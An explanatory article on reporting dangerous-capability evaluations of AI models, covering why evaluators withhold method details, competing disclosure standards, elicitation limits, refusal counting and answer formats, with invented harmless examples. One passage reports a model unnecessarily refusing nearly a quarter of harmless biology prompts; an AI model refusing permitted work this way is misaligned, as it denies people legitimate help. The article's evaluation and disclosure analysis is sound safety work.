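# Describing dangerous-capability evaluation methods without publishing hazardous detail

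## What these evaluations are and why their methods are partly withheld

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can materially help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. AI developers run these evaluations before they release a model, often with help from outside evaluators. They publish the results in a model report, which many companies call a system card or model card. These reports often leave out part of the method, sometimes for good reason, because a complete account of a weapons-related evaluation could help an attacker.

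The practice grew out of a worry that models acquire some abilities their developers did not choose. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that a developer could unintentionally train a model with skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design. Testing was largely improvised at the time. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), evaluators mostly defined an undesirable behaviour and tried to draw it out of the model with bespoke methods. By November 2026, testing had become regular enough that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorted its evaluations by the risk level each one informs.

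Developers use the results to decide who may use a model and which safeguards it needs to refuse or block harmful requests once deployed. In July 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat that product as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards tied to that level. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its judgments of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, in their *System Card*. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic released the more restricted version to the public and gave only vetted users direct access to the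 other.

The second half of that judgment is a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability (an inability claim). Developers usually base such claims on low scores or observed failures. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 made the same kind of claim, partly because the new model had not improved on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

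*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model.

### Three designs, and the parts of a full description

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, names three main designs.

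- In a benchmark, the evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results.
- In a red-teaming exercise, experts probe the model by hand and follow up whatever looks promising.
- In a controlled trial, or human uplift study, some participants work with the model and others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and the evaluator compares how well the two groups do.

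Evaluators often combine methods. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran several benchmarks and had its virologists question the model directly. A trial with human participants would have been hard to fit into the 18 days between SecureBio's first access to the model and its final report.

Whatever the design, an outsider needs to know roughly the same things about it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, break them down into 28 criteria, which fall more or less into six parts. An invented and harmless case shows what the parts are. Suppose a society of stage magicians fears that hecklers will use an AI model to expose tricks during a show. The society's threat model, its description of who might cause harm, by what route, and which AI ability would help them, is an untrained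 spectator who types in what happened on stage and gets back the secret. A full description of the society's test would cover:

- Tasks: what the model has to do, how many items there are, and why they stand for the ability in the threat model. Here the model reads 60 accounts of performances and explains how each trick works.
- Grading: how answers turn into a score. Two working magicians might mark each explanation, or the society might use an autograder, an AI model that grades another model's answers.
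- Model setup: which version of the model the society tested, with which safeguards switched on, which prompts, and what scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps.
- Attempts: how many tries the model gets at each trick, with how much time and computing power, and how the tries combine into a score. One common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
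- Experts: who wrote the items, who marked the answers, and who supplied the human baseline, the score of people given the same or a similar test.
- Interpretation: what the society would conclude from which score, and whether it decided this beforehand. It might fix a rule-out threshold, a score below which it concludes that the ability of concern is absent.

### Four reasons to withhold

Evaluators hold back parts of such a description for four different reasons, and what cures one does little for another.

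An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. The philosopher Bostrom set out the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), which gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example. In a test, the hazard is mostly in operational content, meaning detail that would itself help someone carry out a harmful act or defeat a safeguard. The magicians' answer key is full of it, since it explains 60 working tricks. The magicians can black out the explanations or print a stand-in item about a trick that everyone already knows. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that work on AI measurement, recommends much the same for real tests. It advises evaluators to keep hazardous datasets private and publish how they built and validated them, with metadata and possibly synthetic examples.

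An attention hazard is a risk that arises from pointing people to a harmful possibility, even without instructions. Bostrom treats it as one kind of information hazard, but its remedy is different enough that it helps to consider it separately. He argues that someone who wants to do harm faces a vast search among possible methods, and that drawing attention to the potent ones shortens the search even if every method is already in print. Suppose all 60 tricks are in old library books. A heckler could still use a list of the eleven that the model explained best to decide which pages to read, even if the explanations were blacked out. The magicians would have to report coarser results, such as one average for "card tricks". They would also have to do it quietly, since an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that what is hidden is valuable.

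Contamination is a reason to withhold test items even when they are harmless. Published items can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing a few items and keeping the rest private. The AAIMES Network notes that this also helps detect contamination, which is a likely cause if a model does much better on the public items than on the private ones. How much to withhold is still in dispute, though the network thinks it must be a large proportion, because developers can use released items to generate similar training data. The testing company Gray Swan, on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives contamination as its reason for keeping benchmark items private. OpenAI went further for one exploratory biology test, building it from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, according to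 a description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Contamination is not a reason to withhold the grading method or the number of attempts.

Commercial secrecy protects the developer, or the evaluator who built the test. For example, the company behind the model might have written scaffolding that makes it much better at reasoning about performances. A heckler learns little from reading about the scaffolding, but a rival company could copy it. The natural remedy is to show the withheld details to an independent body that is not a competitor and is bound to confidentiality. That body then publishes an attestation, which is a public statement confirming that it has seen the details and giving its conclusions from them.

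### Why the reason has to be public

Different reasons for withholding methods call for different remedies, so a developer that states its reason gives outsiders something to check. If it cites contamination, outsiders can ask why it also withheld the grading rules. If it cites trade secrets, they can ask whether a government institute has seen the material. If it says only "withheld for safety reasons," they have no such specific question to ask, and the motive may have little to do with safety. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists reputational and legal risk among the things a company avoids by not publishing findings.

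Commercial and safety reasons for withholding information can be hard to separate, as a recent dispute shows. It concerned the speed of AI research rather than misuse, but the reporting problem is the same. The non-profit evaluator METR studied how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's own work, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern could be losing a lead over competitors or hastening a race that the company considers dangerous. When a House of Commons committee asked for the basis of the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, answered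 that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could also accelerate others. White declined to give the committee the omitted material and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Still, METR's readers know who made the redactions, the stated reason for them, and how much of the evidence they affect, which is more than many model reports offer.

California has written part of this into law. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Contamination is not a permitted ground, which probably matters little because the law requires only summaries of assessments, not test items. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety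 and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a public log for research generally, listing the categories of withheld material, who signed the decision and when it will be reviewed. Company practice is looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's single-sentence promise to publish results while minimising information hazards and protecting commercially sensitive information, and recommends setting redaction criteria in advance.

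### The two questions an outsider asks

A reader with an incomplete model report is trying to work out whether the test measured the right ability and whether the evaluator tested the model at full strength.

The first question is validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If the magicians had offered four possible explanations for each trick, the model could have scored well by elimination, but a spectator in a theatre has no such list. If all 60 items were card tricks, the score would be weak evidence of how well the model can explain stage illusions. A reader can spot either fault from a decent description of the tasks and the grading, without learning how any of the tricks work.

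Whether a test shows a model's full ability depends on elicitation, the work done to draw that ability out. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the same model can perform very differently on the same task depending on prompts, tools and scaffolding. A test score is therefore closer to a lower bound on ability, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models it that way. If A is the best score the model could reach with any elicitation method, and s is the score it reached with the evaluator's method, then s ≤ A, leaving aside chance, contamination and lenient grading. A high s shows that A is high, but a low s doesn't show that A is low unless the evaluator's method was close to the best available. Claims that a model lacks an ability therefore need more support than claims that it has one.

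A low score therefore has at least three possible explanations: the model may lack the ability, the evaluator may have failed to draw it out, or the safeguards may have blocked the answers. The way evaluators count refusals can by itself reverse a conclusion. Suppose the magicians' model refuses 24 of the 60 items and correctly explains 27 of the other 36. It scores 45% (27/60) if refusals count as failures and 75% (27/36) if they are left out. With a rule-out threshold of 50%, the society could dismiss the danger based on the first score but not the second.

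SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations built on the same underlying model. On one benchmark of misuse tasks, every configuration with full production safeguards refused every request, while a variant without the biological safeguards scored 69.8%. A reader with only the safeguarded results would see no sign of that capability. For its knowledge tests, SecureBio published "refusal-corrected" scores, which exclude refused questions. It explained that these scores measure what the model gets right when it answers, not how much help an ordinary user would receive.

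Refusals can be counted, but weak elicitation is harder to detect because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not do the task or nobody gave it the right tool. An outsider can judge the elicitation only from the description of the setup and the attempts, which developers have commercial and safety reasons to keep vague. A low score from a hired outside evaluator can also reflect weak elicitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that such evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time.

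## How to decide which details are safe to publish

Someone at the developer or the evaluator has to decide which details of a test go into the public report. Since March 2025, several bodies have published rules for that decision. The rules agree that a report should name the scientific field and the type of test, and that it should not print a set of weapons questions with their answers. They disagree about much of the rest, including the scaffolding and the reasoning that leads from a score to a judgment of risk.

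### The existing rules

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology tests, published in March 2025 after discussions with experts, sort 18 kinds of information by audience. Eleven can go to the public, including the research question, the models tested, an example task, the main findings and the study's limitations. Four go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers: the full threat model, the in-depth methods, the detailed interpretation of results, and "model enhancements" such as scaffolding. The other three, specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets, stay with the few parties who need them to keep the model safe.

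The Frontier Model Forum's default is to share information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so will create no information hazard or attention hazard. The Forum marks eight of the 18 kinds of information with an asterisk because the right audience depends on what the test finds. For example, an evaluator would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test exposed an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise the risk of biological harm. The evaluator can share such a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to July 2026, still lists the tiers as preliminary.

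STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria, starts from what a reader needs. McCaslin and colleagues expanded a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of the co-authors, had written for analysing reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and published the standard in August 2025. Three criteria cover the threat, nine cover how the test is built and graded, three cover elicitation, three cover the model's scores, five cover the human baseline or another point of comparison, and five cover the interpretation. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only a stated minimum. To check whether reviewers would agree, McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two real model reports using a late draft, and then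 clarified the wording.

McCaslin and colleagues wanted their reporting standard to produce informative reports without demanding much extra work or any hazardous detail. Biosecurity experts and people familiar with the companies' tests flagged criteria that looked sensitive, and the team removed or adapted them. Developers can leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if they confirm in the report that an independent body has seen it and that body supplies an attestation. The standard covers only the reporting, so a poor test could earn full marks if the report described it fully enough for readers to see that it was poor.

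The AAIMES Network's 2026 post treats openness as the default. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says its Canadian counterpart wrote the post. The post distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and developers, who may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it. It also lists three kinds of material to withhold: datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial testing that could help malicious actors, and test sets at risk of contamination.

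| Part of the description | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues | AAIMES Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Research question public; full threat model for trusted networks | Public: type of actor, route to harm and AI ability | Public: purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents |
| Example task | Public, without hazardous specifics | Public, with a sample answer and a note on whether the task is typical; redactions allowed | Possibly a synthetic example |
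| Grading | Public if needed to assess the scores; in-depth methods for trusted networks | Public: who wrote the answer key, how graders worked, how far they agreed | Public: the formula or code, and the instructions to human graders or the autograder |
| Scaffolding and other elicitation | Trusted networks; effort or general principles may be public | Public in detail, except sensitive methods | Public settings and prompts, except adversarial techniques |
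| Scores | Public in summary | Public, with a measure of uncertainty | Public, with confidence intervals |
| Reasoning from score to risk | Risk level public; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public, including thresholds and what would have changed the conclusion | Public: what the results can and cannot support |
| Ways past safeguards | Private until fixed or until a set period ends | Omitted, if a third party has seen them | For developers and trusted government bodies |

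Experts dispute how much of the elicitation to publish, and the Forum acknowledges that many of them want more of it in the public tier. The disagreement over publishing the reasoning from score to risk gets less attention but matters as much. The Forum worries that a detailed interpretation could itself reveal something hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues answer that a score means little to readers who don't know how the evaluator interprets it, and that fixing a threshold before the test makes the interpretation more impartial. Both can be right, because the reasoning includes both a threshold and an account of how the model could help an attacker. A statement such as "a score below the novices' average rules the ability out" doesn't help an attacker, but an explanation of exactly which step in an attack the model makes easier might. An evaluator can publish the threshold and its justification,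 and share the explanation of the step only with trusted readers.

### How BioTIER turns a judgment into a rule

Anyone applying these rules has to decide what counts as hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues give examples, such as detailed information on acquiring a chemical or biological weapon or on completing a critical part of an attack. Two careful people could still disagree about whether a paragraph is detailed enough to count. SecureBio has a way to settle many of these cases in advance. Under its principles for model assessment, it decides what to withhold as hazardous by checking whether the material falls within the refusal set of BioTIER, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or by doing both. BioTIER is a benchmark that SecureBio released in July 2026.

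SecureBio built BioTIER for a different job, which is to check whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts in three sets of decreasing risk:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on a very narrow range of the most dangerous topics. Models should refuse them for everyone, with a possible exception for specially vetted people who test safeguards.
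- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts on legitimate research that someone could misuse. Models should refuse them for the general public and answer them for verified researchers.
- Related Biology has 144 prompts on harmless topics, including many that sit close to dangerous ones. Models should always answer.

The refusal set combines the 398 prompts in Catastrophe Avoidance and the dual-use set. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval across three rounds of expert review.

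If a model should not give general users a piece of information, a public report should not either, because it reaches the same people as a public chatbot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model tested on BioTIER, describes that benchmark as a measure of refusal under one specified policy for general users.

The benchmark works as a rule because its writers divided each set into themes, which are areas of biological risk, and each theme into categories of particular mechanisms, methods or areas of knowledge. An editor can therefore look up a doubtful sentence in a draft report instead of debating how dangerous it feels. A sentence that matches a category in Related Biology stays. One that matches a category in the dual-use set comes out of the public version, though verified researchers could perhaps still see it. Almost nobody should see a sentence that matches a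 category in Catastrophe Avoidance. Experts made the difficult judgment of how dangerous each category is before anyone knew how the model would score, and a second editor can check the first one's lookup.

Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts judge risk thresholds subjectively, that edge cases may persist and that the taxonomy will need periodic review. The lookup covers only biology, so an editor cannot use it to decide whether to publish a piece of scaffolding, a score or a method of attacking computer networks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* limits access to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request it, so most readers cannot repeat the lookup in full.

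Editors also risk withholding too much when harmless details are close to hazardous ones. Of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the refusal set, 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts. Its unnecessary refusals clustered in the topics closest to the dangerous ones. A cautious editor would probably make the same kind of error, and nobody outside could count the errors. SecureBio's option of consulting outsiders helps with hard cases, but it brings back some of the case-by-case judgment that the list was meant to replace.

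### A procedure for sorting

No one set of rules covers every kind of detail. Together they support a procedure of four questions, which an editor can ask about each detail in turn:

1. Would this detail help someone carry out a harmful act or defeat a safeguard?
2. Could it do so in combination with other published details?
3. Would the answer to either question change with the result of the test?
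4. If the detail is hazardous, what could replace it?

The question of whether a detail would help an attacker covers only operational content, not contamination or commercial secrecy. Many details pass easily, such as the number of tasks, the number of graders and the hours that human participants spent, because it is hard to see how an attacker could use them.

To check what details reveal in combination, an evaluator reads the draft alongside whatever else is public, including earlier reports and any paper that describes the benchmark. The AAIMES Network recommends carefully analyzing what readers could infer from shared information about adversarial tests, and the same check makes sense for other parts of a report. For example, if an evaluator hides a model's score on the sensitive tasks but publishes its total score and its score on the ordinary tasks, anyone can find the hidden score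 by subtraction.

Before the test begins, an editor can decide what to publish if the score is very high and what to publish if it is very low. This makes it harder to come up with a safety reason for secrecy only after seeing an awkward score.

Under the rules, an evaluator can replace a hazardous detail in several ways. A category, such as "a virus" instead of the virus's name, shows that a task is relevant. A count shows how large the test was or how often the model refused. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving a measure of effort, such as hours of work, when the elicitation methods are too sensitive to publish. A grader's qualification, such as "microbiology PhD", shows that the grader could judge the answers and keeps the grader anonymous. A synthetic example shows the format of the real tasks, and also their difficulty if the evaluator explains how the example compares with them.

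Evaluators can combine these replacements. McCaslin and colleagues redact the organism and the steps of the answer from a sample item, but the reader still learns that the answer contains four protocol steps of about 600 words in total, and that the question ranks in the 54th percentile for difficulty. The editor must then ask the same questions about each replacement, because some reveal too much. For instance, if a category has only one member, publishing the category reveals the name.

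### The procedure applied to an invented test

Suppose an evaluator has written 50 private tasks. In each, the model reads about a laboratory experiment that went wrong and must find the fault and suggest a fix. Thirty tasks concern everyday techniques and 20 concern techniques that the evaluator's experts consider sensitive. A version of the model without safeguards solves 31 tasks. The table lists the full details only by type, and all its contents are invented.

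| Full detail, by type | Publishable version | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, with the route to harm and the points where help matters | "A person with basic laboratory training who needs help when experiments fail" | Any way to check that failed experiments are what holds such a person back |
| Texts of the 50 tasks | "50 open-ended tasks, 30 on everyday techniques and 20 on sensitive ones", with a synthetic task about a school yeast experiment that produces no gas | The chance to find mistakes in the tasks or compare their difficulty with the synthetic one |
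| Answer key | "One point for the right fault and a workable fix; two microbiology PhDs wrote the key and two others checked it" | Any way to see whether the key rejects good answers that its writers didn't expect |
| Agreement between graders | The full statistic | Nothing |
| Prompts and scaffolding | "Web search and a calculator; 300 hours of work on prompts and tools over five weeks" | Any way to tell whether those hours went into the right things |
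| Scores for each technique | "31 of 50, or 62% (95% confidence interval 48% to 74%)" | Whether the model did well on the sensitive tasks or mainly on the everyday ones |
| Identities and work histories of the people in the human baseline | "12 biologists with PhDs, eight hours each, internet access but no AI; average 27 of 50" | Little, unless most of them specialised in the same technique |
| Rule-out threshold | "Below 40%, fixed before the test" | Nothing |
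| A way past the deployed model's safeguards, found during testing | Nothing until the developer fixes it, then a statement that it existed | Until the fix, a correct idea of how strong the safeguards are |

The scores for each technique are the hardest to sort. A score contains no instructions, but a list of the sensitive techniques the model handles best is an attention hazard, like the list of best-explained tricks in the magicians' test. If the model had failed at all the sensitive techniques, publishing the scores would be mostly harmless and would reassure readers. Publishing only the score on everyday tasks does not solve the problem. If that score were 24 of 30, readers could work out that the model solved 7 of the 20 sensitive tasks.

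Publishing only the total hides how many of the solved tasks were sensitive. The model could have reached 31 by solving 28 everyday tasks and 3 sensitive ones, or 13 everyday tasks and 18 sensitive ones. A biosecurity expert would find the second result far more worrying. The evaluator could convey some of this information by setting a separate threshold for the sensitive tasks beforehand and reporting only whether the model passed it.

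### Where the procedure can go wrong

The check for combinations can never be complete, because an editor cannot know everything that other people have published or will publish. Almost any fact could form part of some dangerous combination, so a strict editor could use the check to justify publishing nothing. A reasonable safeguard is to require anyone who objects to a detail to name the inference they fear and the documents someone would need to make it. A colleague who did not write the draft can then try to make that inference. STREAM makes this a little easier, because McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the model report itself, which puts most of the material in one place for reviewers, but also for attackers. Evaluators can keep a record of what they have released and check each new report against it, but they cannot withdraw a detail that becomes dangerous later.

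Deciding what to withhold based on an evaluation's result can reveal that result. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that researchers may keep most potentially harmful information private if a model crosses a danger threshold. It also reports that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Readers who know this pattern could infer from a sudden gap in a report that the model may have crossed the threshold.

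Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose 30% of a developer's models score high on a dangerous ability. The developer withholds the scores for each topic for 90% of those models, but for only 5% of the others. When a reader finds these scores missing, the probability that the model scored high is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

The gap has raised the reader's estimate from 30% to 89%. If the developer withheld these scores for every model, the estimate would stay at 30%.

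This matters less when the developer announces the risk level anyway, as the Forum recommends. Readers already know that the model is dangerous, so withholding the scores hides only where the danger lies. Marshall and colleagues did something similar when they found that one theme in the Catastrophe Avoidance set was a blind spot for most of the models they tested. They published the finding but replaced the theme's name with a code, so readers learned that the blind spot existed without learning which theme it was.

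For results that do need protection, the evaluator can choose the report format before the test and use it whatever the score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a suitable summary, which covers the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations without the detailed evidence, and could include a standard rating. But a uniform format also removes detail from reports of low scores, where readers need it most to judge a claim that the model lacks a capability.

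That drawback is smaller than it looks, because few details become more dangerous when a model scores high. The answer key should always stay private, because it would help a human attacker however the model performed. Evaluators can always publish the number of graders, the rule-out threshold and the hours of elicitation work, because these are harmless whatever the result. The uniform format is needed mainly for fine-grained scores. Vulnerabilities are a separate case, since the evaluator can disclose them after they are fixed.

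The most serious weakness is that whoever decides which details are hazardous often has an interest in the outcome. A developer that wants to release a model has reasons to classify an unflattering detail as hazardous. In its own reports, SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them redact results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings. It also commits to stating whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, so readers know when to be careful. These rules do not apply to a report that a developer writes about its own model.

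The people who write the rules for deciding which details to publish have interests too. The Frontier Model Forum's members are AI developers. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER, although Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the taxonomy or the prompts. The AAIMES Network asks evaluators to disclose such relationships. Disclosure lets readers take these interests into account, but it gives whoever applies the rules no reason to withhold less. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* goes further and proposes a formal procedure for adjudicating information hazards.

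In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose to discourage withholding by giving less weight to safety claims whose evidence is not public. The plan covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A claim would get full weight if its evidence were public, and strong but qualified weight if a confidential panel or approved auditors could examine it. If nobody outside could examine the evidence, the claim could appear only as context and could not support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold. Authors who chose confidential review would have to justify their redactions publicly, and the panel could reject that choice if the material was not sensitive enough.

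This gives authors a reason to withhold as little as they can. It also penalises honest evaluators whose tests are too dangerous to share, and those may be the most realistic tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this drawback because they think a claim should be no stronger than the evidence others can examine. Their argument is strongest for claims that a model lacks a capability, since a low score could also come from weak elicitation. Model reports do not go through a conference panel, but readers can apply the same standard. If nobody outside the company has examined the evidence that a model is below a danger threshold, readers can treat the claim as the developer's opinion.

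## Describing the tasks

Readers of a model report usually have to judge a weapons-related test without seeing any of its questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three comparatively detailed reports from spring 2025 and found no sample questions in any of them. Readers therefore depend on the evaluator's description of the tasks, which can be accurate but lack the detail they need to judge the test.

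### A description that was too thin

Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions, which Reed and colleagues attribute to the consulting firm Deloitte. According to the report, the questions tested knowledge of "biological weapons" and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues point out that a reader cannot tell from this description whether the model had to retrieve facts or to reason and plan, whether the questions were precise or open-ended, or whether a good answer required a general summary or fine technical detail.

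Suppose the model had scored 80%. If the questions tested textbook facts, the model is about as useful as a library. If they required planning, it could replace some of an experienced colleague's advice. If they tested fine technical detail, it might help someone who already has a plan and is stuck. A low score would be just as ambiguous, since a model that gets exact technical values wrong may still plan well.

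### What a fuller description can contain

An outline of the threat model lets a reader check that the tasks fit the person the evaluator is worried about. Testing whether a model would help a team of experienced virologists takes different questions from testing whether it would get a beginner started. The type of person, the general route to harm and the kind of help are usually safe to publish, but the exact step where attackers tend to get stuck is not.

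A single verb, such as recall, plan, design or troubleshoot, can often describe the skill a task tests. Naming the skill lets readers check whether the test measures the kind of help described in the threat model. Sometimes the test's name is enough to identify the skill. In OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the heading "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" gives the answer format, the field and the skill. Another heading, "Biorisk knowledge", gives no format and only a rough idea of the skill. Naming a skill is one of the safest disclosures, but the description becomes dangerous when it ties the skill to a particular organism or procedure.

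A task category adds the field and the kind of work, so readers can check what the test covers. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology and modestly higher on human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised biological knowledge. A single biology score would have hidden these differences. SecureBio also separates knowledge tests, in which the model answers difficult questions, from agentic tests, in which it works through a multi-step task. Categories as broad as university course names are safe to publish, but a much narrower one can point to a particular danger, especially if it is published with a high score.

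Publishing the number of items is harmless, and readers can use it to work out how much luck could have affected the score. On a set of 33 questions, each answer moves the score by about 3 percentage points. A model that gets 20 right scores 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 75%. If it gets 200 right out of 330, the score is the same but the interval narrows to about 55% to 66%.

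That calculation treats the questions as a random sample of everything the evaluator could have asked. They seldom are, so the reader also needs to know how the evaluator chose them. If the writers threw out every question that an earlier model got right, the next model may look weak partly for that reason. It is safe to publish a procedural rule, such as "two reviewers had to agree on the answer", but a rule such as "we kept the questions on the four techniques that matter most" becomes hazardous once it names the techniques.

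Difficulty matters because scores are less informative when a test is too easy or too hard. A new result can hardly show progress if every recent model has scored above 95%, and another low score gives little indication of how close a model is to succeeding if none has scored above 5%. An evaluator can express difficulty through earlier models' scores, the time a specialist needs, or the share of specialists who succeed. These figures are safe to publish for a whole set of tasks, but a breakdown by topic can be an attention hazard. A redacted sample question, if the evaluator can make one, helps readers judge the skill, format and difficulty together.

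### The Opus 4 description, rewritten

Anthropic's description might have read as follows with these details added. The author invented everything in this illustration except the subject and the number 33.

The 33 private questions represent a person with a biology degree and no weapons experience asking the model for advice. Specialists drafted 60 questions and kept the 33 whose answers two outside reviewers agreed on. Ten questions ask for facts that appear in textbooks. Twelve give a goal or an incomplete plan and ask the model to put stages in order or find a mistake. Eleven ask for technical detail exact enough for a trained person to act on. The model answers in its own words, with one sentence for a factual question and up to a page for the others. All 33 questions concern real hazards. Biology graduates with a search engine could answer nine of the ten factual questions, but only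 two of the other 23.

This version names no organism, technique or stage, but it separates recall, planning and technical detail. It also allows a more useful score. Suppose the model answers 16 of the 33 questions correctly. If 9 of those are factual, 5 are about planning and 2 are technical, the model mostly repeats what a search engine would find. If the split is 5, 3 and 8, the model is worse at textbook facts but supplies details that a search would not, which is more worrying.

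Splitting the score by skill is safer than splitting it by topic, because an attacker would learn that the model is good at technical detail but not which details. A developer might still withhold the split if the deployed model had weak safeguards.

Readers would have to trust how the evaluator sorted the questions, and the sorting can be wrong. A question that seems to test planning tests recall instead if the model saw the plan in a published paper during training.

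### How the answer format changed a finding

Publishing the answer format does not help an attacker, and omitting it can badly mislead readers. Reed and colleagues show this with the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. For its April 2025 report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier model o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

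On this kind of troubleshooting, o3 scored nine points higher than o1 in the stricter format but no higher in the single-answer format, so a reader who saw only the single-answer scores would miss the improvement.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached saturation, the point at which a test stops separating better models from worse ones. Saturation can occur well below a score of 100% if the remaining questions have faulty answer keys or are far too hard for any current model. On the single-answer version, o1 may already have been getting nearly every question that could be answered with partial knowledge, in which case o3's extra knowledge would have added almost nothing to its score.

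An invented question about baking shows how this happens. A loaf has failed to rise, and the model receives five statements about the cause. In the single-answer version, only one is true, so a model that can identify old yeast as the cause gets the mark even if it can't predict what salt or cold water does to dough. In the stricter version, any number of the statements may be true, and the model has to judge all five. A blind guess succeeds one time in five in the single-answer version but one time in 32 in the stricter one, because five true-or-false statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

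The stricter format also magnifies small differences. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole question right with probability p⁵. Values of p that roughly match the two models' real scores are 0.81 for o1 and 0.85 for o3:

0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35 and 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

A four-point gap in judging single statements becomes a nine-point gap in the score. Real questions are less regular, but the gap still grows whenever one mistake loses all the marks for a question.

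The two comparisons differed in more than format. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran the later comparison itself. OpenAI also could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. In that report, OpenAI disclosed that it had changed the format of ProtocolQA, another benchmark on laboratory protocols. According to its explanation, quoted by McCaslin and colleagues, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

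Readers who don't know the format can also misjudge progress over time. In late 2026 SecureBio measured GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out the questions it refused. That is 17 points above o3's 44% in SecureBio's recommended format, which is presumably the right comparison. A reader who compared it with the 59% in the o3 report instead would see almost no progress in a year and a half. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts, or ways of finding the answer without the relevant knowledge. Shortcuts therefore probably explain little of the original score, unless the new version is easier in some other way.

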